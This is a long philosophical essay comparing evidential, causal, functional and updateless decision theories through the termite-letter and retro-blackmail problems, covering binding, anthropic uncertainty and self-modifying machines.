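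Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not remove the correlation if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", meaning she doesn't think her choice depends purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. On this view, EDT and CDT disagree only when an agent expects hidden factors to influence what she does.

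If a predictor foresees even 1% of the cases where Eve fails to carry out a decision, that is enough of an advantage to make paying ratifiable.

David Lewis thought that a decision theory should also guide people who know themselves less well. He agreed that the tickle defense keeps a fully rational agent out of Newcomb problems, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he asked what a partly rational agent should do if she can't tell how strong her beliefs and desires are before she acts. Huttegger replies that every normative theory makes demands that real people can't meet, and that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT. This is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't help an ordinary homeowner. EDT may still advise her to pay if the predictor understands her better than she understands herself.

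Khan shows that Huttegger's model doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every problem. In Khan's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10 units and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. A sophisticated form of CDT recommends fleeing with probability 0.474. Under the version of Huttegger's model that Khan finds most plausible, an evidential agent almost never arrives at this answer. Where she ends up depends on the initial sum of the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and the probability that he is there given that she flees. If the sum is below 0.9, she ends up certain to flee, and if it is above, she ends up certain to stay.

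For problems with the payoff structure of Newcomb's, Khan proves that as long as deliberation makes the state independent of the act, the agent chooses the option that is better in both states, whatever her initial inclination. Eve would therefore refuse to pay even if she was at first strongly inclined to pay. But the model assumes that deliberation removes the correlation between state and act, and deliberation can't do that if the predictor is certain to have foreseen whatever she finally does.

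## Does the fault lie in evidential reasoning or in updating on the letter?

The evidential homeowner conditions on both her act and the letter when she values paying. Her critics usually object to her conditioning on the act, because it leads her to take paying as a sign that her house is sound. But paying is a sign of this only once she has the letter, so she could keep EDT's way of valuing options and apply it without updating on the letter. A theory that works like this is called updateless. It uses the beliefs the agent held before the observation to pick the best policy, then follows that policy.

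### Evidential choice before the letter

Updateless EDT assigns a value to each policy π, such as "refuse if the letter comes":

V(π) = Σₛ P(s | π) × u(π, s)

Here *P* is her beliefs before any letter arrives, when neither policy is evidence about termites. The policies differ only in how much money goes to the predictor, so an agent who follows updateless EDT refuses to pay, however accurate the predictor is.

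An ordinary evidential agent agrees with all of this until she hears that a letter has come. If she gives termites a 10% chance, she will spend up to $900 on a device that forces her to refuse. Once she has the letter, she would rather pay, and if she bought the device, she now wants it removed. Suppose the manufacturer will do this for a fee. If she keeps the device, she will refuse, so the letter means she has termites. If she has it removed and pays, an infallible predictor foresaw both steps, so the letter means the house is sound. By her reasoning, removal is worth any fee below $999,000. The device is useless if she can have it removed for less than that, because the predictor will forecast that she removes it and pays.

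Her preference changes when she learns about the letter, regardless of what the predictor has already done. Suppose the predictor made its forecast last week and a letter may be in her mailbox. Before she looks, EDT still recommends binding herself to refuse, because doing so is no evidence of termites and is good evidence that she won't lose $1,000. After she finds a letter, EDT recommends paying.

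### Is it enough that she could have bound herself?

A defender of EDT might blame the homeowner's situation rather than the theory, because she would have refused if she had been able to bind herself in advance. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines this kind of defense, which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had used in 2004 for other puzzles. In one, an agent is offered infinitely many slices of apple. Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but taking infinitely many leads to disaster. They concluded that such cases show the value of being able to bind oneself and don't count against standard decision theory. The general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

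The Binding Principle would help evidentialists a great deal, because it would let them excuse EDT's failures but leave CDT with one. In Arntzenius's baseball case, an evidential agent who can bind herself commits to betting on the Yankees before she hears any prediction, and then does as well as a causal agent. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, she commits to taking one box before she sees what is in them, and the predictor puts in the million. Binding doesn't always help a causal agent in this way. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, she can't affect it by binding herself, so she takes both boxes.

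Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a bad choice in the original one. He compares the defense to some causalists' reply to Death in Damascus, that an agent would do better if she could choose her city at random. Randomizing would help her only because Death could no longer predict her. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody thinks a theory may ignore its bad results for agents who aren't omniscient.

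A weaker principle is more plausible. If no theory lets an agent avoid a bad result without binding herself, it would be unfair to blame any particular theory for that result. This principle doesn't help EDT with the termite letter, because a causal agent refuses to pay without binding herself.

Meacham also describes a rule that does without binding. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she could. Let a comprehensive strategy be a function that assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, where a problem includes her beliefs at the time. The rule ranks strategies by what Meacham calls committal expected utility:

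V(strategy) = Σ_w P₀(w | strategy) × u₀(w)

P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial beliefs and values, and *w* ranges over possible worlds. This is the evidential version; a causal version replaces the conditional probability with a causal one. The theory later became known as cohesive decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein count it among the theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

Meacham wrote before anyone had described the termite letter, but the rule applies to it directly. If the recipient's initial beliefs don't link termites to how she would answer such a letter, her best strategy is to refuse. She needs no willpower or earlier promise. She need not have thought about predictors before the letter came, because the rule depends only on what she would have chosen to commit to.

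### How much should she set aside?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a similar view in an essay on whether people can control the past. He finds EDT more attractive than many philosophers do, and he doubts some of the standard counterexamples, including the smoking lesion and the baseball case. The termite letter troubles him most. He suspects that an attractive version of EDT would require agents to follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to, judged without some of what they now know.

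Part of his reason is a second termite case, in which the predictor is more aggressive. Once a year it predicts whether the owner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. If it predicts she would, it leaves her house alone, and otherwise it infests it with termites. Either way, it sends her a letter explaining what it has done. By the time she reads the letter, the house is already sound or infested, as in the original case. A causal agent therefore keeps her money and gets termites every year, while an evidential agent pays and never gets them. Carlsmith finds paying more intuitive here, and suggests stipulating that the predictor behaves this way however its victims respond, so that refusing cannot deter it.

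If the fault in the original case were simply that the homeowner tries to affect something already settled, paying should look equally foolish in both cases. But updateless EDT, which evaluates policies before any letter arrives, recommends paying only the aggressive predictor. That policy costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $1,000,000, whereas a policy of paying the original predictor costs money and prevents nothing, because it changes only which owners get letters. FDT gives the same result, because the termites depend on the forecast only in the aggressive predictor's case. A committed causalist will say that paying is a mistake in both cases.

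Carlsmith doesn't know how to choose the standpoint in general. An agent might go back to the moment before the letter, to her childhood, or to a state in which she knew nothing. She may now think many of her childhood beliefs were foolish, and she may never have known about the predictor's scheme without also knowing the facts she is supposed to set aside. The same question arises for Meacham's theory, whose "initial" beliefs could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal thinker in her place. Meacham offers a variant for agents who would rather rely on their present state of mind. It uses their current values and their current best estimate of what their initial beliefs were.

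In the termite case, refusing is the better policy whether the prior chance of termites is 1% or 90%, so the choice of prior doesn't change how the owner should respond to the letter. When she evaluates the policy, she can use everything she has learned about her neighborhood, her foundations and the predictor's record. She has to set aside only the letter's arrival, provided that nothing else she knows links termites to how she would reply.

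### Three kinds of reasoning, with and without updating

The next table shows what each kind of reasoning recommends if the predictor is infallible. In the first column the agent updates on the letter, and in the second she chooses a policy using the beliefs she had before it arrived.

| Reasoning | Updates on the letter | Chooses a policy by earlier beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Pays | Refuses |
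| Causal | Refuses | Refuses |
| Functional | Depends on the order of the steps | Refuses |

Causal reasoning leads to refusal in both columns because neither the owner's act nor her policy causes or removes termites. Even if her policy influences the forecast and so gives her control over the letters, a policy of paying still costs her money.

The functional agent who updates is harder to classify, because she both revises her beliefs in light of the letter and supposes that her decision procedure outputs "pay". The order of these two steps matters. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question of order by treating the letter as an input to the procedure and never conditioning on it.

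Suppose she updates first. Let *r* be her probability of termites after reading the letter. She then supposes that the output is "pay" and recalculates whatever depends on the output. The termites don't, so their probability stays at *r*, but the forecast and the letter do:

V(pay) = −$1,000,000r − $1,000(1 − r)

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000r

She refuses, though her reason to refuse weakens as *r* grows. If she is certain that she will refuse, she infers from the letter that she has termites, so *r* is 1 and the two values are equal.

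Now suppose she reverses the steps. She first supposes that her procedure outputs "pay", which means that a letter comes only if the house is sound. Then she conditions on the letter:

P(termites | letter; do(output = pay)) = 0 / (1 − p) = 0

Here *p* is the prior probability of termites. The numerator is zero because, under this supposition, no infested house gets a letter. If she supposes "refuse" instead, the same steps give termites a probability of 1. She now has the same figures as the evidential agent, so she pays, although she never treated her act as evidence.

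For a causal agent, it makes no difference whether she conditions on the letter before or after supposing an act. Her act comes after the letter, so supposing a different act doesn't change the letter or its causes. In a functional agent's graph, the letter depends on the output of her decision procedure through the forecast. The letter is then a common effect of the termites and that output, so conditioning on it after supposing an output brings back the selection effect that misleads the evidential agent.

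So an agent pays when she lets the forecast change with the choice she supposes and then holds fixed that the letter came. EDT does both when it updates. CDT doesn't do the first, because it keeps the forecast as it was, and an agent who chooses by her earlier beliefs doesn't do the second. Updating isn't enough to make someone pay, because causal agents update and refuse. Evidential reasoning isn't enough either, because updateless EDT refuses, and it isn't necessary, because a functional agent who conditions on the letter last also pays.

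The termite case alone therefore can't show whether an evidentialist should give up evidential reasoning or updating on the letter. Her view of Newcomb's problem gives her a reason to give up updating, because she would still take one box under updateless EDT but would have to take both if she adopted causal reasoning.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares theories by the average utility of the agents who follow them. It proves that CDT does better than EDT if the agents have correct models of their situation and the theory they follow affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. The second condition holds for the termite letter, where a disposition to pay loses an owner money only if she pays. It fails in Newcomb's problem, where an agent's theory also influences what the predictor puts in the box. The theorem thus supports refusing to pay without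 supporting two-boxing. But it ranks EDT and CDT as whole theories, so it doesn't separate the effect of evidential reasoning from the effect of updating.

Giving up updating protects an evidential agent only from correlations that the letter creates. Suppose that stubborn people tend to refuse demands for money and also tend to skip house inspections, so that 11% of owners who would refuse have termites, compared with 9% of those who would pay. Stubbornness explains both the refusals and the extra termites. Before any letter arrives, the expected loss is $110,000 given a policy of refusing and $90,910 given a policy of paying. Updateless EDT therefore pays, unless the owner already knows how stubborn she is. Causal and functional agents still refuse, because paying the predictor doesn't cause the house to be inspected.

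### Does updateless choice ignore what she knows?

The owner who refuses on updateless grounds can seem willfully ignorant. She has the letter and knows that paying would be far better news than refusing. Under updateless EDT, she should refuse anyway, because that policy would have saved her money in a situation she now knows she isn't in.

The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes this objection in a discussion of other puzzles. It argues that an agent who can still commit herself should choose the commitment that looks best at the time. If she made no commitment, the essay finds no reason for her to decide as though she were still in her earlier position, since the world in which things turned out differently doesn't exist. By this reasoning, an owner who hears of the termite scheme in advance should bind herself to refuse, and an owner who first learns of it from the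 letter should pay. These choices are consistent because EDT ranks only the acts available to an agent, and a commitment makes some later acts unavailable. Schwarz raises a similar objection to FDT in a case of ordinary blackmail, where someone already facing a blackmailer no longer has the option of not being blackmailed.

Meacham responds to the complaint that an agent should do what is reasonable given her current beliefs, not her initial ones. He thinks this complaint is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends, the complaint assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means whatever the committal theory recommends, an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable given her current beliefs. He adds that the committal theory does use new information, because a comprehensive strategy can prescribe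 one act after a letter and another after an exterminator's report. The agent uses her initial beliefs only to rank the strategies.

An artificial agent can choose between whole policies and still go on learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly evaluates policies, acts on the best one and then updates its beliefs on what it observes. It judges each policy by the worst environment it considers possible, and the environment may depend on the policy, as in Newcomb's problem. The agent isn't strictly updateless, because it re-evaluates policies with its new beliefs.

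The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) are closer to ordinary EDT. Such an agent has beliefs about complete universes that include itself. It conditions on each possible action, which rules out every universe where it acts differently, and prefers the action that leaves most of its probability on universes with high rewards. Under certain conditions, its predictions become indistinguishable from the true probabilities. This accuracy wouldn't stop it from paying when it receives the termite letter, because the evidential homeowner, who pays, also has correct probabilities.

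Complaints about ignoring evidence are weaker in the termite case than in some others. With transparent boxes, Meacham's evidential agent leaves behind $1,000 that she can see and could take for free. The homeowner who refuses to pay keeps her $1,000, and a causal agent who has updated on everything would also refuse. Only someone who already judges acts by what they indicate will think that the homeowner has sacrificed anything.

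But an evidentialist who adopts an updateless theory because of the termite letter has to accept its other results. Meacham mentions two that he finds counterintuitive. One is leaving the visible $1,000 behind. The other concerns an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar and knows that she will probably drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the theory she should go, even though she doubts that she will stay sober.

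### Could the recipient be a simulation?

An evidential agent may be able to refuse to pay without giving up updating. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating her, the simulated homeowner also reads a letter and decides what to do. The simulated owner can't know that she is simulated, because then her response would be a poor guide to the real owner's. The real owner has the same experience, so she can't be sure that she is real. Not knowing which of several observers in the world one is is called self-locating or anthropic uncertainty. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) argues that this uncertainty changes what decision theories recommend in many problems with predictors, and makes their reasoning "more updateless".

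On this argument, the homeowner has learned less than she seems to have. She knows she is looking at a letter, but not that the predictor sent a real one, because a simulated letter would look the same. If she would pay, a simulated letter is compatible with termites.

How much this helps her depends on how she should form beliefs about whether she is the real owner or a simulated one. Suppose the predictor runs exactly one simulation of each owner, whatever the state of her house, and the simulated owner always responds as the real one would. The next table shows who sees a letter.

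| State of the house | If she would pay | If she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | Only the simulated owner | The simulated owner and the real one |
| No termites | The simulated owner and the real one | Only the simulated owner |

One rule, the self-indication assumption, weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who have the agent's evidence. Take 1,000 owners who would pay, 100 of whom have termites. The infested houses account for 100 observers with letters, all simulated. The 900 sound houses account for 1,800, half of them simulated. An observer who sees a letter and pays should therefore give termites a probability of 100 in 1,900, or about 5.3%. Among 1,000 owners who would refuse, the infested houses account for 200 observers and the sound ones for 900, so the probability is 200 in 1,100, or about 18.2%. For any prior *p*, the formulas are:

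P(termites | sees a letter, pays) = p / (2 − p)

P(termites | sees a letter, refuses) = 2p / (1 + p)

Paying is still evidence that the house is sound. If the homeowner cares about the real owner's money whether or not she is the real owner, she expects to lose about $53,600 if she pays and $181,800 if she refuses, so she pays. The possibility that she is simulated weakens her reason to pay, lowering the limit on what she would pay from $1,000,000 to about $136,000.

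In Soares and Fallenstein's original stock-market case, weighting worlds by the number of observers reverses the machine's decision. With this weighting, refusing raises the probability of a scandal only from 0.4% to 0.8%. The machine's expected loss is about $1.2 million if it refuses and about $100 million if it pays, so it refuses.

Another updating rule uses evidence only to eliminate possible worlds. A world keeps its prior weight as long as somebody in it has the agent's evidence. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class. Here, every world contains someone who sees a letter, if only in a simulation, so the letter eliminates no worlds. The probability of termites is therefore *p* whether the homeowner pays or refuses. Her expected losses are the same as they were before any letter, so she refuses.

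A third rule weights a world by the proportion of all its observers who have the agent's evidence. In this example it gives the same result as the self-indication assumption, because every world has the same total number of observers. If the agent is a payer, a world with a sound house still gets twice as much weight, relative to its prior, as a world with termites.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a forum post, suggests that the possibility of being in a simulation would make both EDT and CDT updateless. For EDT and the termite letter, this holds only under some assumptions. An agent who weights worlds by the number of observers chooses almost as an updateless agent would if there are many simulations, because adding or removing one real recipient then makes little difference. With the usual sums and a 10% prior, she refuses only if the predictor runs at least 200 simulations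 of her.

The argument also needs a simulated owner who cares about the real one. Suppose instead that each owner cares only about herself and expects to lose nothing if she is simulated. Then only the case where she is real matters to her. In that case, her house is sound if she pays and has termites if she refuses, so she pays under all three rules.

### Choosing between the rules

An evidentialist who wants to refuse might adopt the minimal rule for that reason. The Sleeping Beauty problem provides a similar argument for the rule. Scientists toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember any earlier waking. Before the experiment, they offer her a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, they offer her another bet, which loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. A tiny bonus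 on every bet breaks ties in favor of accepting.

If Beauty weights worlds by the number of observers, she gives tails a probability of two-thirds when she wakes. If she also follows EDT, she reasons that whatever she does now, she does at every waking, so accepting would bring her $10 on tails. Her expected gain is 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0, plus the bonus, so she accepts. Because she also took the first bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her probability and once in her winnings. With the minimal rule, she gives tails a probability of one-half, expects to lose $5 by accepting, and declines.

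*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues against using such results to choose a rule. Beauty could avoid the sure loss by committing in advance to take only the first bet. If she made no commitment, the second bet is a good one by the beliefs she has when she wakes. The essay also calls it odd that her credence in tails should depend on whether she accepts EDT or cares about her other wakings. And the minimal rule doesn't always protect evidential agents. The essay cites an example by Vincent Conitzer in which agents act alike without having the same evidence, and an evidential agent who uses the minimal rule still accepts bets that together guarantee a loss.

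Likewise, the fact that a rule would save the homeowner $1,000 is no evidence that it describes her situation correctly. The minimal rule may still be right, but it needs another justification, such as the view that she could not have been any other observer, so the number of other observers is not evidence about her situation.

*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) changes what Beauty maximizes but not her beliefs. She sizes her bets by the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. Her plan before the experiment then matches what she wants to do when she wakes, and nobody can sell her a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. This result depends on her choosing how much of her wealth to stake. The termite predictor demands a fixed sum and offers no bet, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

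All of this assumes that the predictor simulates the homeowner in enough detail for the simulation to wonder whether it is real. A predictor could instead study her past behavior, or prove from an agent's source code what it will do. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a commentary on Carlsmith's essay, distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her. A predictor can reason accurately about the algorithm's result without simulating the whole person. According to the commentary, that is enough to make the prediction depend on the algorithm, which is what a functional agent cares about. It gives an evidential agent no reason to think she might be a simulation.

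Even slight doubt about the predictor's method is enough to make her pay. Suppose she accepts the minimal rule and cares about the real owner's money, but thinks the predictor may have made its forecast without simulating anyone. If it simulated no one, someone who pays after receiving the letter can't have an infested house. With a 10% prior and the usual sums, she refuses only if she is at least about 99.5% sure the predictor simulated her.

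## What does retro blackmail add?

The termite letter costs an evidential agent money but doesn't harm a causal agent. Soares and Fallenstein devised retro blackmail to show that CDT also has a costly weakness, and that a causal agent able to rewrite its own code would fix only part of it. They first present a simpler case, counterfactual blackmail.

### Counterfactual and mechanical blackmail

The victim is again a machine that has grown rich on the stock market, and the blackmailer is an honest AI researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day and then activates unless the machine pays $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when quite sure that the machine will pay.

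Once the virus is in place, a machine that follows CDT pays, because paying costs it $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A machine that would refuse loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus. An evidential machine also pays. Once it knows that the virus is in place, paying is better news than refusing and has better effects.

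If a machine that follows causal decision theory learns that someone is about to steal its code, it will spend up to $100 million to bind itself to refuse to pay. The thief would then read the new code and predict a refusal, so making the change would cause the machine to avoid the threat. But once the virus has appeared, the same machine would rather pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail has the same structure, but a program replaces the threatener. The blackmailer demands $1,000, and if the agent doesn't pay, the program does $1,000,000 of damage to each side. Even the blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running, so the agent has no reason to suspect a bluff. Eve and Carl, the evidential and causal agents, both pay. Fiona, the functional agent, refuses, because if her procedure outputs "refuse", the blackmailer never starts the program.

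Fiona's answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that the blackmailer threatens someone who would pay, and *b* the chance that she threatens someone who would refuse. If *c* is the demand and *D* is the damage, then:

V(pay) = −a × c

V(refuse) = −b × D

Fiona refuses if b/a is less than c/D. With these sums, and a blackmailer who always threatens payers, she refuses as long as fewer than 0.1% of refusers get threats. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs her $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but by their method refusing would then cost her only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

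### The original source code

In retro blackmail, the sums and the virus are the same, but the researcher now works from the code that the machine started with. Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the machine's original source code.
2. The machine, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to modify itself. It could, for example, make itself unable to pay.
3. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the machine will have modified itself and whether it will pay.
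4. The researcher releases the virus if confident of payment.
5. If the virus is in place, the machine pays $100 million or loses $150 million.

The researcher's forecast depends on what a copy of the machine, started from the original code, would do with the same opportunity to modify itself. The researcher never inspects the modified machine. If the researcher did, the modification would cause a different forecast, and a causal machine would therefore modify itself. The next table shows what the machine loses, assuming that it pays if it can.

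| | The copy declines the change | The copy makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| The machine declines the change | $100 million | $0 |
| The machine makes the change | $150 million | $0 |

Making the change seems like the obvious choice, because a researcher who sees from the original code that the machine would make it has no reason to release the virus.

A causal machine declines. Its choice has no effect on the copy's choice, so it holds the column fixed and compares the two rows. If the copy declines, the virus is coming anyway, and a machine that can't pay will lose an extra $50 million. If the copy makes the change, the machine is safe whatever it does. Declining is therefore never worse and sometimes better. Let *s* be its probability that the copy declines. In millions of dollars:

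V(decline) = −100s

V(make the change) = −150s

The machine loses $50 million × s by protecting itself, so it would pay any smaller sum to avoid the protection. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine that is certain its copy will decline. It would spend $49 million to stop someone from installing the change, because it expects to lose $149 million in total that way instead of $150 million. The machine's beliefs are also consistent, since it declines too, as it expected the copy to do.

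If the machine is certain that its copy will make the change, its two options are tied at zero and it has no reason to decline. Any doubt about the copy makes declining look better, and that doubt grows if the machine treats its own inclination as evidence of what the copy will do.

The machine has the opportunity to make the change and understands the threat, but it concludes that the change would only do harm. The researcher therefore does not win by denying it a chance to defend itself. The machine would reach the same conclusion before the theft, provided that it expected the thief to get the original version of the code.

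### Why the machine's successor pays too

Before describing retro blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein consider whether designers need to worry about decision theory at all. An intelligent machine has a reason to improve the way it makes decisions, so perhaps its designers could leave the matter to the machine. Soares and Fallenstein test this idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma between a machine that uses causal decision theory and an exact copy of it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The machine can modify itself before it is copied, and both machines can modify themselves afterwards.

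At the first opportunity, the machine binds itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it misses that opportunity, it declines the second. Its goals are the same, but the copy now exists, and the machine can no longer alter it by changing itself. Both then defect by the same reasoning, and each gets 1.

CDT therefore recommends that a machine running it switch to a rule that evaluates every later choice as of the moment of the switch. This successor, called "son of CDT" in online discussions, will do well against predictors who read its code after that moment, but it will treat a forecast based on any earlier version of the code as something it can't influence. It therefore pays in retro blackmail, as will any successor it designs, because the forecast is based on the original code, which always predates the change.

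Like the agents in the previous section, a causal machine can pick the policy that was best by the beliefs it held before an observation. Such a machine refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail because, judged from before the theft, its policy is part of the code that the researcher will read. This method fails in retro blackmail because a policy chosen now has no effect on the original code. The calculation is the same as before, with "a policy of refusing" in place of "make the change". Whatever the chance that the copy would pay, the machine expects a policy of refusing to cost it 1.5 times as much as a policy of paying.

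One solution is to have the machine judge its policies from a time before anyone wrote its code. The policy would then be a cause of the original code, and even causal reasoning would favor refusing. But this works only if the two related agents have a common origin. If two programmers who have never been in contact write the same program, the two programs will always choose alike, even though there is no earlier moment at which one program's policy could have caused the other's.

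### Treating the copy's choice as one's own

Soares and Fallenstein want a machine to reason that its copy has the same code, is considering the same change, and will come to the same conclusion. Only the top-left and bottom-right entries in the table are then possible. The machine compares losing $100 million with losing nothing, and makes the change. This idea later became subjunctive dependence in FDT. A machine that uses FDT doesn't need to modify itself, because it and any copy of it already refuse to pay.

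An algorithm based on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory illustrates the idea. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. It starts with the best and searches for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to it. It finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, since the researcher threatens machines that pay. It does find a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, because the researcher's copy of the machine would also refuse. It therefore chooses to refuse, without examining the other outcomes.

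No real computer could run this algorithm, because it has to determine whether a proof exists even when no search would settle the question. It also requires certainty, so it can't handle a researcher who is right only most of the time. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a partial definition of a good choice.

They also describe a game in which this algorithm does badly. A human and a machine that can predict her perfectly each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both win nothing. The human trusts the machine to predict her and writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would win nothing. A blackmailer could try something similar by resolving to threaten everyone, whatever they would do. A functional agent who knew this would pay, because refusing prevents the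 threat only if the blackmailer's decision to make it depends on a prediction of the agent's response.

Schwarz objects that treating other people's choices as one's own can make an agent worse off. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children. A causal agent with the same father has none and lives happily.

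*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this comparison is unfair because only the functional agent shares a decision theory with his father. If the causal agent's father had also followed CDT, the father would have had no children either. The point is fair, but the functional agent is still miserable for the sake of something already settled. Retro blackmail is an easier case for FDT because the machine and its copy run exactly the same code, whereas a son has little reason to think that his father's reasoning matched his own so closely.

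### A causal agent who might be the copy

Causalists can also reach the same answer if the researcher makes the forecast by running a detailed simulation. The machine might then be the simulated copy, in which case its choice causes the researcher to release the virus or hold it back. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) investigates this approach to decision problems with predictors in general.

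Suppose the machine thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares only about the real machine's money. If it expects its counterpart to decline the change, then making the change loses nothing if it is the copy and $150 million if it is real, an average of $75 million. Declining loses $100 million either way. If it expects its counterpart to make the change, then making the change loses nothing. Declining loses $150 million if it is the copy, because the researcher will threaten a real machine that can't pay, and nothing if it is real, again an average of $75 million. The causal machine therefore does better by making the change, whichever it expects.

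As with the termite letter, this helps only if the predictor runs such a simulation. Otherwise the machine declines as before. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* makes a related point about CDT: the policy that looks best beforehand depends on the standpoint and on how the predictor makes its prediction.

### What would an evidential agent do?

Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT "suffers from similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons", but they don't work through retro blackmail for an evidential machine. We can do so using the table. If the machine makes the change, that is conclusive evidence that the copy does too, so the machine expects to lose nothing. If it declines, the copy also declines, the researcher releases the virus, and the machine pays $100 million. The machine therefore makes the change, and would pay up to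 $100 million for the opportunity.

The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Let *q* be the researcher's chance of forecasting correctly, the same for both kinds of machine, and suppose that the researcher acts on the forecast. In millions of dollars:

V(make the change) = −150(1 − q)

V(decline) = −100q

Making the change is better whenever the researcher is more than 60% accurate. A causal machine still declines at any level of accuracy.

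The remark about instability is correct in one sense, since EDT, like CDT, sometimes recommends that a machine stop following it. But retro blackmail reveals a fault in CDT that EDT does not share, because a causal machine turns down the protection that an evidential machine accepts. The researcher can take money from an evidential machine only if the machine has no chance to modify itself before learning of the virus.

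The evidential machine has a different flaw. Its successor takes for granted whatever the machine observed before the change, whereas a causal machine's successor ignores its connection to forecasts made from earlier versions of the code. Suppose the evidential machine's first chance to modify itself comes after it has seen that the virus is in place. Making itself unable to pay would then mean a certain loss of $150 million instead of $100 million, so it declines and would spend up to $50 million to avoid the change. One participant in the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends this attitude, arguing that the only justification for deciding not to update is that the policy will help in the future, so an agent who expects no such help might as well update.

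An evidentialist also loses the advantage if it relies on the tickle defense, which depends on self-knowledge. If the machine can work out from its own code what the copy will do, its choice gives it no further evidence about the copy. It then has the same figures as the causal machine, so it declines and loses $100 million.

### "You are being blackmailed"

Schwarz thinks FDT gives absurd advice to someone who has already been threatened. In Schwarz's example, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion unless he pays her $1. Exposure would ruin him. Stormy is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and Donald is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so he gains nothing from a reputation for refusing. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz doesn't see how this is relevant to Donald, who is already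 being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

Schwarz accepts that it can be useful to be the kind of person who refuses to pay. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime might build one that refuses. But in Schwarz's view this doesn't make refusing rational, and among people who actually face the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse.

*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* defends FDT by arguing that this comparison is irrelevant, because functional agents don't get blackmailed in the first place. This works if the blackmailer is infallible, but Schwarz stipulates that Stormy isn't. A better reply is that her mistakes change what FDT recommends. If exposure would cost Donald the equivalent of $1,000,000 and Stormy always threatens people who would pay, then under FDT he should pay the dollar if she threatens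 more than one in a million of those who would refuse, and refuse if she threatens fewer.

In the comments on Schwarz's report, a reader makes the same point about fallible blackmailers. Schwarz answers that, at some level of reliability, FDT still requires Donald to accept ruin to save $1. That is true, and a functional theorist has to defend refusing in that case. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly defend it. Their agent Fiona refuses even when she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, because agents who choose this way lose less on average. Schwarz replies that average success across a population is the wrong test, and would rather compare how well the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

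Schwarz also suggests a way to avoid blackmail without giving up CDT. If Donald is proud enough that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, CDT recommends refusing. Stormy can foresee this and will leave him alone. *A reaction* objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it, since the story specifies what Donald wants.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz distinguishes deciding to do something from carrying out an earlier plan. Someone who has bound herself in advance makes no decision when the time comes, but acts as a kind of automaton. A rational person might therefore take one box, or refuse a blackmailer, although she could never rationally decide to do so on the spot.

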